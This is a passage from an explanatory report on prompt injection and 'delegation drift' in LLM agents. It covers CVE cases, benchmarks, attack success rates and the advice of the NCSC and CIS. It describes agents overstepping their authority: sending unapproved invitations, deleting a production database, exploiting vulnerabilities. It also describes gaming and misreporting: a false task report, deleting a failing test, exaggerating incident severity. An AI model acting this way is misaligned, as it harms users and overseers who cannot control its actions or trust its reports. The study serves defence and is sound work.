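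Researchers studying prompt injection sometimes use the term "task drift" when planted text diverts an agent from the user's task. Unlike delegation drift, task drift results from an attack. The agent also adopts someone else's goal, whereas in delegation drift it is normally still pursuing the user's.

Deliberate misconduct is harder to distinguish from drift because the two differ in why the model acted, and a log records only what it did. Sonnet 4.6 openly reported the calendar invitations it had sent, which suggests overzealous help more than concealment. The false report about the immunization record looks worse, but the lead agent had delegated the work and may not have known what the workers did. Li and colleagues distinguish constraint drift from reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in the measure of its success, but their example of deleting a failing test could be either.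 The Decentralized Identity Foundation also notes documented cases of agents that found and exploited system vulnerabilities to exceed their authority, which is more serious than the word "drift" implies, whatever the motive.

### When the user seems to have implied permission

Priya also wanted the follow-up to feel appropriate "given the team's familiarity with each other" and their usual style. An agent could plausibly take that as a reason to look up who had voted. Cao and colleagues still count the lookup as drift, because the task required only the poll's overall result. They included such vague wishes to give agents a realistic reason to seek more information.

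Their verdict on the calendar invitations is easier to defend, because the invitations went to other people under Priya's name and she could not withdraw them unnoticed. The idea of an implicit red line works well for actions like this, since most professionals would ask first, but less well for harmless reading. When the purchasing agent opens last month's email to check an agreed price, whether it crosses the line depends on if the reply needed that price and what the office normally allows.

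Xu and colleagues avoid this difficulty by stating the reserved actions in every task, so their verdicts are clearer but provide little evidence about limits that users leave unstated. Li and colleagues concede that an instruction such as "be careful with this data" differs in kind from an access rule. They propose writing a limit in checkable form only when it determines whether a critical action may go ahead, and leaving other limits to written policy or human review.

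### When the platform leaves a colleague's resource open

Several agents often share a system in which each can technically alter the others' work. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, studies two such settings, a software release system and a queue of security incidents. Each agent has a written record of what it is responsible for. If P is the set of actions the platform permits and D the set the agent was assigned, a violation is an action in P but not in D that changes something belonging to another agent:

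permitted ∧ ¬within delegation ∧ changed state

Under this definition, an agent that cancels another agent's job has exceeded its authority, even though the platform allowed it. Kanchi compares this to an engineer restarting another team's service without being asked. The comparison is persuasive because organizations rarely rewrite access rules for each assignment, so being able to take an action is weak evidence of being authorized to take it.

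The definition requires a changed state, which makes violations easy to detect but excludes cases where an agent only reads a colleague's confidential files. Cao and colleagues would count that as data drift. The definition also depends on a clear record of who owns what, which many workplaces lack.

Even with a clear record, an agent can cause harm while staying within its own assignment. In the incident queue, an agent can exaggerate the severity of its own incident and so take a scarce slot from another agent. It has changed only its own incident, and Kanchi does not count this as a violation of delegated scope. One could reply that responsibility for an incident never included permission to misreport it. To rule out misreporting, the assignment would have to specify how the agent may use its resources as well as which ones it may use.

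### When planted text only suggests the next step

Cao and colleagues add cues to tool replies that could lead an agent to overstep, and argue that these cues are not injections. Their clearest example is a field showing that someone named Priya had created seven earlier polls. The field contains no tool name or request, whereas the injection they compare it with is a command to retrieve the polls. Other fields in the same test are closer to advice. One marks calendar invitations as recommended, and another describes voter profiles as possibly useful for tailoring the follow-up. The rules for writing these fields allowed evaluative language but no commands.

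The grammar of a message doesn't reliably distinguish delegation drift from prompt injection, because an attacker can suggest as well as command. Suppose a supplier's email mentions that an offer ends at five o'clock, and the agent sends an acceptance without the manager's approval. This is delegation drift if the supplier was honestly stating a deadline, but prompt injection if an impostor invented the deadline to make the agent act before the manager could look. The email is identical in both cases and contains no instruction to the agent.

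Kanchi describes a similar case in which an insider changes only the list of actions that an agent sees, leaving its task and permissions alone. Kanchi's study excludes prompt injection, but an insider who does this to harm a colleague's work is steering the agent through its input. A careless developer could produce the same list with no attacker involved.

The label therefore depends on who wrote the text and why, which the agent usually cannot know. The agent can still apply the manager's limit, because an acceptance needs her approval whether or not the deadline is real.

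## How do these weaknesses differ from ordinary software bugs?

People who fix ordinary security bugs usually rely on four features. The code departs from a specification, which states what the program should do. The fault has a location, often a line or two of code. A tester can reproduce the failure by repeating the same input. And a patch removes the fault for everyone who installs it. Not every bug has all four features, since faults that depend on timing can be hard to reproduce and many specifications have gaps, but most of the process for reporting and fixing vulnerabilities assumes them.

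### SQL injection and the parameterized query

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, a bug that has all four features. Programs send requests to many databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a company's website lets suppliers look up an order by typing its number into a box. A careless programmer might build the request by joining fixed SQL to whatever the supplier typed. The database receives one string and uses punctuation to tell commands from values. A visitor can end the value early by typing the right punctuation, and the database then treats the remaining text as a command.

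The specification is clear that the box should look up an order and do nothing else. The fault is in the line of code that joins the two pieces of text, and the same input triggers it every time.

The patch replaces that line with a parameterized query, which sends the command and the value separately. The program first gives the database a template with a placeholder for the order number. The database parses the template, which settles what the request will do. The program then supplies the visitor's text as the placeholder's value. Because parsing is over, punctuation in that text has no special effect. The database looks for an order whose number matches the text, finds none and returns nothing.

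This works even if nobody recognizes the text as an attack. The database engine can never interpret the input as an instruction, as David C writes in the post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The remedy spread slowly. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. After a decade of breaches, better defaults made the bug rare on websites.

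### Why a context window has no placeholder

A language model processes the supplier's email, the manager's request and any tags used to distinguish them in the same calculation. It has no parsing stage that ends before the untrusted text arrives.

An order number never has to change what a database query does, but a supplier's email often should change what the purchasing agent does, for instance by leading it to check one price list instead of another. An interface that stopped the email from influencing the agent's actions would also prevent the agent from doing much of its work.

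Researchers at UC Berkeley developed a method called "structured queries", which is the nearest equivalent to a parameterized query. IBM's *How to prevent prompt injection attacks* describes it as progress on a problem that is difficult, if not impossible, to solve in many generative AI systems. Conventional code puts the developer's instructions and the outside data into separate formats, and the researchers train a model to follow only the developer's instructions. The code can guarantee the format, but the model's behavior still depends on training, so the method makes attacks less likely to succeed without ruling them out.

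David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection in current language models the way they can eliminate SQL injection. He considers the comparison dangerous because experienced web developers may expect a similar fix. A different architecture might keep instructions and data apart, but developers cannot patch today's models to do so.

### The four features compared

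| Feature | SQL injection | Prompt injection | Delegation drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departs from a specification | Yes. Input alters a command that should be fixed | The outcome is clearly wrong, but no exact rule separates requests the model should follow from those it should ignore | The specification is the user's sentence, plus whatever the user left unsaid |
| Has a location | The line that joins the strings | Usually none in the code. The behaviour comes from the model and its whole context | Sometimes a handoff, which an agent writes anew in each run |
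| Can be reproduced | The same input gives the same result | The same email may work once and fail the next time | Single runs vary, but the rate can be stable |
| A patch removes it | Yes | A patch can close one route or block one consequence | A patch can enforce a limit that somebody has written as a rule |

Reproducing a prompt injection means measuring how often it succeeds, because a model's output varies. *CWE-1427*, the entry on language model input in the public list of software weaknesses maintained by the US nonprofit MITRE, therefore recommends running the same test case several times, and testing again whenever developers change the model or its weights. A passed test of a parameterized query remains valid until someone edits the query, but a passed injection test may stop being valid when the model's supplier releases an update, even if the application's own code is unchanged.

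Delegation drift is harder to recognize as a fault. There is no attacker, the input is well formed, and every tool call passes its permission check. An agent that sends a reply without approval violates only an instruction the manager typed.

Researchers have to turn such sentences into something a program can check before they can detect violations automatically. Cao and colleagues listed forbidden tool calls for each of their 648 tasks, with 3,911 points at which an agent might overstep. Their software compares each call with the list. It misses any overstep the designers didn't foresee, so they acknowledge that they may underestimate drift in very capable models. The job is easier when users say what they are withholding, as in the tasks of Xu and colleagues. Three annotators audited all 600 of those tasks and agreed on 99.5% of their judgments, but the researchers still had to correct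 88 defects in the annotations.

Drift can be located to some extent. Xu and colleagues use a language model as a judge to identify the first handoff at which a limit weakened or disappeared. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) reports an experiment that isolates the effect of wording. When agents received the original record of what was blocking an action, they kept every constraint and took no forbidden actions. When they received a compressed or reworked version, constraints weakened, although the underlying permissions had not changed. In one case, a missing authorization became an optional check for the next agent.

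A reviewer can point to the sentence in the handoff that caused the problem, but correcting it fixes only that run, because the agent will write a different handoff next time. A lasting fix requires redesigning how the system passes on limits.

Drift is also more repeatable than one might expect, given that no faulty line of code causes it. Cao and colleagues ran their tasks four times, and the share of runs with drift barely changed between rounds, with a standard deviation below two percentage points for every model. Among the three models that drifted most, a task that produced drift at least once did so in about 83% to 86% of its runs. Drift this consistent is unlikely to be random noise. A developer can use it to test whether a change has helped, but not to identify which part of the model to change.

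### The confused deputy

Some conventional bugs have no obvious location either. The best-known example comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler that could write debugging information to a file the customer named. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Hardy's team gave it a licence to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging information. The customer had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler replace the billing records with debugging information.

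Hardy could not blame the code that wrote the debugging file, because it was correct when written and became wrong when the team added the licence. Checking for the billing file's name would not have been enough, because the directory held other sensitive files and would later hold more. The rules about who could open which file kept growing until stating them in full took fourteen "ands" and "ors".

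Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from two sources, the customer and the licence, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for a particular file. His remedy was a capability, a reference that identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. The customer would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer with no right to use the billing file could not pass the compiler a capability for it.

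Prompt injection fits this pattern well. The outsider who emails the purchasing manager cannot open the confidential contract, but the manager's agent can. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) describes the problem for agents in general: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

The comparison with the classical confused deputy holds less well for the remedy. Tymshare's compiler received the customer's file name through a fixed parameter, so its programmers always knew which request came from the customer and could have attached a capability to it. A language model has no fixed parameter for this and may misjudge whose request it is carrying out. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that, unlike the classical kind, it will always carry some risk.

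Software outside the model can still apply part of Hardy's idea. David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A supplier has no right to send out the company's contracts, so the purchasing agent should not be able to send them while reading a supplier's email. The rule is appealingly simple, but it would also stop the agent from opening the company's internal price list, which a supplier has no right to open but the agent may need for its reply.

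Delegation drift is closer to the case in agency law of an agent who exceeds the scope of a legitimate assignment than it is to the confused deputy. A confused deputy is exploited by someone who lacks its authority, but nobody has tricked the worker that sends an unapproved reply.

Part of Hardy's diagnosis does apply to LLM agents. The worker's credentials let it send mail, but its task comes from the manager, and nothing connects the two. A capability that let the worker send only a text the user had approved would connect them. The worker could then send nothing else, even if the handoff badly garbled the user's instructions. But someone would first have to turn the user's instruction into that capability.

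### The advice of the NCSC and the Center for Internet Security

If no patch will remove prompt injection, organizations have to manage it as a continuing risk. David C advises them to reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do, mainly with conventional software that limits the agent's actions. Monitoring also helps, because an attacker will probably need several tries, and failed tool calls may reveal the early ones. He warns buyers about products that claim to stop prompt injection. An organization may have to avoid using a language model where it cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He expects that without such planning, prompt injection could cause a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused.

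*Prompt Injections* (March 2026), from the US nonprofit Center for Internet Security, reaches similar conclusions for state and local governments. These governments have adopted generative AI quickly. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* cites a 2025 survey in which 82% of 51 state and territorial chief information officers said their employees used it in daily work, up from 53% a year earlier.

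In *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026), the Center for Internet Security attributes prompt injection to models that cannot reliably distinguish legitimate instructions from malicious ones. It recommends least privilege, an inventory of what AI tools can access, and human approval before a tool runs code or makes a high-impact change such as deleting data.

The NCSC post and the American report share a premise about how models work, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Their advice would still be sound if that premise proved too pessimistic. It also helps against drift, because an approval step blocks an unapproved email whether an attacker caused it or the agent exceeded its instructions.

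### Do CVE numbers and patches make prompt injection an ordinary bug?

Companies do report and fix prompt injection flaws. Many receive a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the standard public catalogue of individual vulnerabilities. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, received one in 2025.

GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists a flaw that GitLab disclosed in October 2026. Under certain conditions, a logged-in user could insert content into an AI agent's instructions and possibly cause commands to run under another user's name. GitLab traced the flaw to the way its software assembled the conversation and released three fixed versions. In August, Amazon disclosed a more severe flaw in a set of tools for its Strands agents. A crafted prompt could bypass the step where a person approves code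 before it runs. Amazon rated the flaw 9.2 out of 10 and fixed it in a new version of the tools.

These flaws were in the software around the model, where they could be located and patched. The patches blocked particular routes from text to action but didn't give any model a better way to tell whose instructions it was reading.

A third case, which Amazon disclosed in November, falls in between. Crafted content could cause commands to run in Kiro Web, Amazon's hosted coding environment. According to CIRCL's record, this happened in combination with agents running specific models, and Amazon named five as examples. The fault therefore lay partly in how Kiro handled the content and partly in how some models behaved. Amazon fixed it, and customers did not have to do anything. By contrast, the record for a flaw in REMS, a monitoring product from OpsTree, lists no fixed version. It describes users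 persuading the product's chat assistant to reveal hidden instructions.

CIRCL, a computer-emergency centre in Luxembourg, listed 32 vulnerabilities under this heading in early December 2026. The count is a poor measure of how common prompt injection is. One entry concerns a library call in IBM's operating system for business servers and, judging by its description, has nothing to do with language models. Other vulnerabilities may be missing because someone filed them elsewhere. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, considers it unclear whether the catalogue is ready to record AI vulnerabilities adequately. According to CVE Board minutes, a working group was drafting guidance on when such flaws should receive a number. The group emphasized that most of the issues arise in applications, not in the models.

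Drift is harder to catalogue. A CVE record identifies a product, the affected versions and a flaw. When an agent uses a properly working tool to send an unapproved reply, there may be no flaw to link to a particular version. Some drift comes from faults in ordinary code, such as the faulty gateway Tallam reported, and engineers can patch those in the usual way.

### What does MITRE's entry on LLM prompting cover?

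MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) classifies types of flaw, while CVE numbers identify individual flaws. CWE-1427 covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing users' input from the developer's instructions. MITRE places it under command injection, a long-established type of bug.

This placement suggests that familiar remedies should work, and MITRE does rate cleaning user input as highly effective, though it rates clearly separating user input from developer instructions in the prompt as only moderately effective. The first rating is hard to reconcile with the NCSC's position, but an example in the January 2026 version helps explain it. An application takes two catalogue numbers from a user and asks a chatbot to explain the difference between them. The fix rejects any input that is not a correctly formatted number. This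 is about as reliable as a parameterized query, because a short pattern describes every valid input. The same fix would not work for emails from a supplier, because no pattern describes all the legitimate ones.

A second example is a chatbot whose prompt contains a secret. MITRE first adds an instruction never to reveal the secret. It considers this a significant improvement, but warns that developers need thorough testing and continuous monitoring to confirm that the dangerous behaviour has gone. It says a better design keeps the secret out of the prompt.

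The entry is also narrower than its popular name suggests. MITRE notes that a different entry may be needed when the prompt contains third-party material that the application should not have trusted, as can happen in indirect injection, the form that most concerns agents. The entry gives developers and researchers a shared label, but CIRCL's page still lists its status as "Incomplete".

### How much of the harm comes from ordinary access-control faults?

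MITRE raises a broader objection to treating AI weaknesses as a separate class. Its *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, published in April 2026, lists 17 weaknesses, 13 of which also appear in many kinds of non-AI software. An accompanying note says that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities stem from these common weaknesses. It also suggests that the distinction between control and data may matter less than AI researchers think, because most entries describe insecure behaviour regardless of its cause.

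On this view, an agent that misreads an email and forwards a contract should have had less access, and why it misread the email is secondary. MITRE gives "excessive agency" as another name for execution with unnecessary privileges, a weakness that long predates language models. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) makes a similar point about a coding assistant on the platform Replit that deleted a production database in 2025, although nobody had attacked it. A prompt injection attack would have exploited the same permission model.

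Dantuluri and Sundi found that such controls are often absent. They checked four widely used systems for building or connecting agents against eight security requirements, such as narrowing authority at each handoff and making access decisions outside the model. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight by default, and MCP met some, but most of those only partly. They ran a scenario only in LangGraph and judged the others from code or specifications. They work for a company that sells access controls for agents, but anyone can check what the frameworks provide.

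Under one proposed standard, a system is well governed only if an agent under an attacker's complete control still cannot exceed the authority someone explicitly delegated to it. The standard is useful because it does not depend on the model. It also shows a limit of access control, which cannot stop an attacker from misusing authority the agent already has. For example, an attacker who gets a false bank account into a purchasing agent's draft has stayed within that agent's authority.

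Access control can prevent drift only where someone has expressed the limits as rules. One could reasonably classify the unapproved reply as "missing authorization", another entry on MITRE's list, because no software checked for the manager's approval. That check is easy to specify, but a limit such as "use only what you need" is much harder, and software cannot enforce it until someone decides what the task needs.

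### Could better training make the difference unimportant?

A weakness that rarely causes harm may not need a complete fix. Developers keep improving their models' resistance to injection. According to Help Net Security, the Center for Internet Security accepts in its report that targeted training helps, but not enough on its own.

How much a low failure rate is worth depends on whether someone is looking for the failures. Suppose each attempt at an injection succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

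1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each prompt injection attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is about 63%. Real attempts are not independent. A model may reject the same email every time, and a mail filter may detect a flood of similar ones, but an attacker can change the wording after each failure, which may raise the chance of success over time. By contrast, a correctly used parameterized query reduces the chance of SQL injection to zero, regardless of the number of attempts.

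For many uses, a small chance of a successful attack is acceptable. A company might accept a tiny chance that an attacker distorts a summary of public news, but not the same chance that an attacker redirects a large payment.

Nobody searches for wording that makes an agent drift, so the average rate of drift matters more than the worst case. If training halves the rate at which agents exceed their limits in ordinary work, it should roughly halve the number of unauthorized actions. Training is therefore a more promising remedy for drift than for injection, provided the agent knows the limit. If a handoff left out the limit, training could at most teach the receiving agent to ask before sending anything.

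## How often does prompt injection succeed against current agents?

An attacker with 15 attempts had an estimated 8.5% chance of getting at least one injection past OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests. The security firm Gray Swan supplied the attacks for that test. In a second test, which used OpenAI's own attacks, the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections. This second figure is an average over single queries, so it doesn't measure the chance that one of several attempts works.

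### What counts as a success

To measure an attack success rate, testers build scenarios, each with a task from a user, a set of tools, a place where hostile text can appear and a goal for the attacker. For the purchasing agent, the task might be to draft replies to the week's supplier emails, and the attacker's goal might be to get a confidential contract sent to an outside address. The testers plant the text, run the agent and check whether the attacker reached the goal. The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Some developers instead report the share that fail, so OpenAI's 99.79% means about 0.21% succeeded.

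Testers set the goal in advance because the same tool call can be legitimate or the result of an attack. Siu and colleagues criticize several benchmarks for counting any instruction in outside data as an injection, since the user may want the agent to follow it. Scoring against a fixed goal is simpler but can miss partial successes. If the purchasing agent copied the contract into a draft but never sent it, a test that checked only outgoing mail would count the attack as a failure.

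Benchmarks can also be scored incorrectly. *Gray Swan*, an online summary of Gray Swan's work, reports that the firm and Anthropic found and corrected grading problems in one of the main benchmarks. Results from before and after such a correction may not be comparable.

A low injection success rate also means little if the agent no longer does its job. An agent that ignored all email from suppliers would resist every injection sent that way, but it would also fail to answer the suppliers. Testers therefore need to check that the agent still completes ordinary tasks.

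### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If an attacker makes k independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 1%, that chance is about 10% over 10 attempts and 63% over 100. It first exceeds 50% at the 69th attempt.

Real results can differ widely from what this formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a Gray Swan benchmark for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. The right-hand column shows the formula's predictions, based on the success rate for a single attempt.

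| Attempts | Measured success rate | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The prediction is close at 10 attempts but far too high at 100, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. For example, suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success in ten of 100 scenarios and no chance in the other ninety. The average chance per attempt is 1%, so the formula predicts success in 63% of scenarios after 100 attempts. But the attacker would almost certainly succeed in all ten vulnerable scenarios and no others, a rate of 10%. Using the average in the formula overstates the success rate whenever the chance of success varies between scenarios in this way.

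The formula may also understate the risk, because attempts are not independent if the attacker learns from each refusal and rewords the attack.

If an attacker sends one email to each of 10,000 companies, and each company's agent has a 0.1% chance of obeying it, the expected number of successes is ten, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if most of the companies use the same model, the successes will tend to cluster, because a poor attack may fail everywhere and a good one may work against hundreds of companies before anyone notices.

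### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

The simplest tests replay a fixed list of known attacks. They are easy to run and repeat, but developers can train models to resist attacks like those on the list. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models scored too close to perfect for the tests to show any difference between them.

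AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with 97 agent tasks, dates from an earlier period of testing. When VentureBeat compared the injection tests of four large developers in mid-2026, it listed AgentDojo only for Meta. Anthropic was using the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which Gray Swan maintains with the UK government's AI Security Institute. Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's agreement to find its weaknesses. Gray Swan says ART has 19 scenarios for indirect injection.

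Other tests use an adaptive attacker, which changes its approach based on what the model does. Gray Swan's tool Shade does this automatically and gets up to 200 attempts in a coding environment. OpenAI uses its own automated attacker, GPT-Red, to both train and test models.

Human attackers can also test agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) draw on a large public competition in indirect prompt injection to study agents that process outside material such as emails, documents and code repositories. A public competition can turn up attacks that a single company's staff would not think of. The researchers come from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, the UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Because developers helped write the paper, it is not a fully outside assessment of their models.

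Gray Swan also turns attacks from its online competitions into benchmarks. The 8.5% figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from 1,810 attacks selected from competition rounds in early 2026, before Astra's release. Both the selection and the timing make the figure hard to interpret. Selected attacks are probably stronger than typical ones, which would make the test harder than everyday use. But none of them were developed against Astra, and an attacker who studied its replies might do better.

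Comparing many models fairly also requires holding other conditions constant, because differences in results may otherwise come from differences in the tests. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents what its title calls an "adaptive, isolated-variable method" from a study of 14 models, which eSecurity Planet published in October. Isolating a variable means changing one factor, such as the model or the place where the hostile text appears, and keeping the rest the same.

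### Tools and safeguards

The success rate of prompt injection against the same model can vary widely by setting. In February 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.6, broken down by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. VentureBeat reported that in a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even with no extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface in its extended reasoning mode, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

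One plausible explanation is that an agent using a graphical interface sees everything on the screen, including text from strangers, while a constrained coding environment gives an attacker fewer places to put text. The agent's tools also matter, because an attacker can only achieve what those tools allow. A company choosing an agent to handle its mail should therefore give little weight to a score from coding tests.

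Even a measured success rate of zero has a margin of error. If 200 independent attempts against one scenario all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5% at the 95% confidence level. Testing more scenarios narrows that margin, but only for attacks like those tested.

Safeguards are protections a developer adds around the model, such as a second program that scans incoming text for attacks. With safeguards on, the 78.6% for Opus 4.6 fell to 57.1%, so an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded more often than not. The 31% hijack rate for Anthropic's browser agent, which VentureBeat put in the headline of its mid-2026 comparison, was also measured without safeguards. Figures without safeguards are more useful for comparing models, but customers need the figures with safeguards on because those describe the product they will use.

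Developers' scores also depend on whether they test direct or indirect injection. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol, another OpenAI model, resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. Indirect attacks therefore succeeded nearly 300 times as often (2.87% versus 0.01%). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier generation of OpenAI models. The indirect figure is the relevant one for the purchasing agent because its attackers write from outside the company.

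### Results for 2026 models

The table gives the published results with their test conditions. Only rows from the same test are suitable for comparison.

| Test | Model | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's 1,810 indirect attacks on coding, computer-use and tool-use agents | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% within 15 attempts | OpenAI |
| The same | GPT-6 Astra, safeguards on | 8.5% within 15 attempts | OpenAI |
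| OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% per query | OpenAI |
| ART, 19 scenarios | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 18% at one attempt | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| The same | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 14% at one attempt | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| The same | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.1% at one attempt, near zero at 100 | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Adaptive attacks on coding agents, 200 attempts per scenario | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
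| The same | Claude Fable 5 | 0.41% | Digital Applied |

The ART figures are from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results. The figures for Fable 5 are from Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed Anthropic's system card.

How to interpret Fable 5's 0.41% attack success rate depends on the denominator. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, Fable 5 resisted every attempt in nearly all scenarios. If it is the share of individual attempts that worked, an attacker with 200 tries would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. Either way, Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in the same test.

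Success rates from different tests are hard to compare. Attackers succeeded 0% of the time against Opus 4.6 in a coding test in February, and 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8 in a coding test reported in June. The Opus 4.8 test may have used a stronger attacker or harder scenarios, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic's newer model was weaker.

The figures in the table describe recent models but not the newest ones, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since these tests. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed Anthropic's latest system card on November 11, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on November 17.

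Some developers publish many more injection test results than others. In VentureBeat's mid-2026 comparison, Anthropic had tests for four settings: tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, with 129 environments in the browser test. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 had a single score for known attacks in one setting, and Google had published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. The comparison predates Gemini 4 and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, which shows how the success rate changes over 1, 10 and 15 attempts.

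Customers have no good way to tell whether a model with no published score resists prompt injection well. Developers choose which tests to publish, so they have some reason to leave out poor results. A mediocre score under stated conditions can therefore be more useful to customers than an excellent score with no description of the attacker.

### Do stronger models resist better?

Newer models have mostly resisted prompt injection better than the ones they replaced. In the Gray Swan test, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. On ART, it fell from about 18% for Opus 4.6 to 0.1% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports, based partly on a new benchmark, that Sonnet 5 is more robust than Sonnet 4.6. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026), a claim that fits the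 trend but comes from an employee of the model's developer.

The trend has exceptions. Mythos 5 had the best result to date on Gray Swan's benchmark when it came out in June, but Anthropic also reports that it scored between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests. Opus 4.6 may have been less resistant than Opus 4.5. On a single attempt, Gray Swan's attackers succeeded about 18% of the time against Opus 4.6, compared with 4.7% against Opus 4.5, though the correction to the grading could account for some of that difference.

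A model's general ability does not predict its resistance to prompt injection very well. On ART, Sonnet 4.6 resisted slightly better than Opus 4.6, although Opus is Anthropic's more capable line. In the benchmark that The Decoder reported, the success rate after 100 attempts was 63% against Opus 4.5 and as high as 92% against rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. These were all leading models of the same period, so differences in training are a more likely explanation than differences in general ability.

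OpenAI likewise credits its progress to adversarial training, in which GPT-Red attacks a model and the model learns to resist while still completing legitimate tasks. But Astra is also more capable than its predecessors, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from training and how much from capability.

Training a model against an attacker can also inflate its score on tests that use the same attacker. In OpenAI's internal test, which uses GPT-Red, the failure rate against indirect attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about eighteenfold. In the Gray Swan test, the attack success rate fell only about threefold. The two tests use different measures, but converting the Gray Swan figures to single attempts with the independence formula gives a fall from about 2.1% to 0.6%, which is still less than fourfold. Part of the difference may be that Astra has learned how GPT-Red attacks.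 OpenAI took half the prompts for its jailbreak tests from an attacker that it had kept out of training, but it describes no such precaution for its injection test.

The threefold improvement may not come entirely from the model. OpenAI says that Astra had safeguards on in the Gray Swan test but does not say whether GPT-5.6 Sol did. If Sol ran without them, some of the gain came from these safeguards.

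Another OpenAI test gives some evidence that the improvement extends beyond familiar attacks. An agent with a browsing task had no internet connection but could reach a simulated message board, where posts encouraged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access, among other things. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI designed and repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary work.

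However, an agent that resists prompt injection in one situation may not resist it in another. For example, a test of whether an agent immediately obeys a hostile email would not detect the delayed attacks through memory that Wang and colleagues studied.

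## How often do agents exceed their authority when nobody attacks them?

Researchers measure delegation drift by giving agents ordinary tasks in which they could overstep and recording how often they do. The results range from under 1% of tasks to more than 60% of runs, depending on the model, the task and how many agents share the work. All of these figures come from simulated workplaces, most of which were designed to tempt the agent to overstep, so they do not measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

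### Tasks with a tempting shortcut

Cao and colleagues built the Authorization Drift Benchmark from 648 tasks in seven areas, including office productivity, finance and cloud computing. The agent should be able to finish each task within its limits with some effort, but its tools also let it take an attractive, unauthorized extra step. For example, an agent drafting a follow-up email needs only the contact record it already has, but it could also search private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

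Cao and colleagues wanted shortcuts that agents would really take, so they ran every task four times on each of two models. An automatic check accepted a task only if at least two of the eight runs drifted and at least one made all the required tool calls. The researchers revised tasks that failed, and people reviewed the roughly half that never passed. This selection raises the drift rate, and the researchers call the benchmark a stress test. The selection may also be unfair to Qwen3.6-35B, which was one of the two models used to select tasks and had the highest drift rate, 60.5%.

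The full study covers 13 models and 25,207 runs. Models that finished more tasks generally drifted more. The most capable group, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five Qwen models, finished at least 90% of their tasks and drifted in 43% to 61% of runs. Three Mistral models finished 81% to 83% of theirs and drifted in 24% to 32% of runs.

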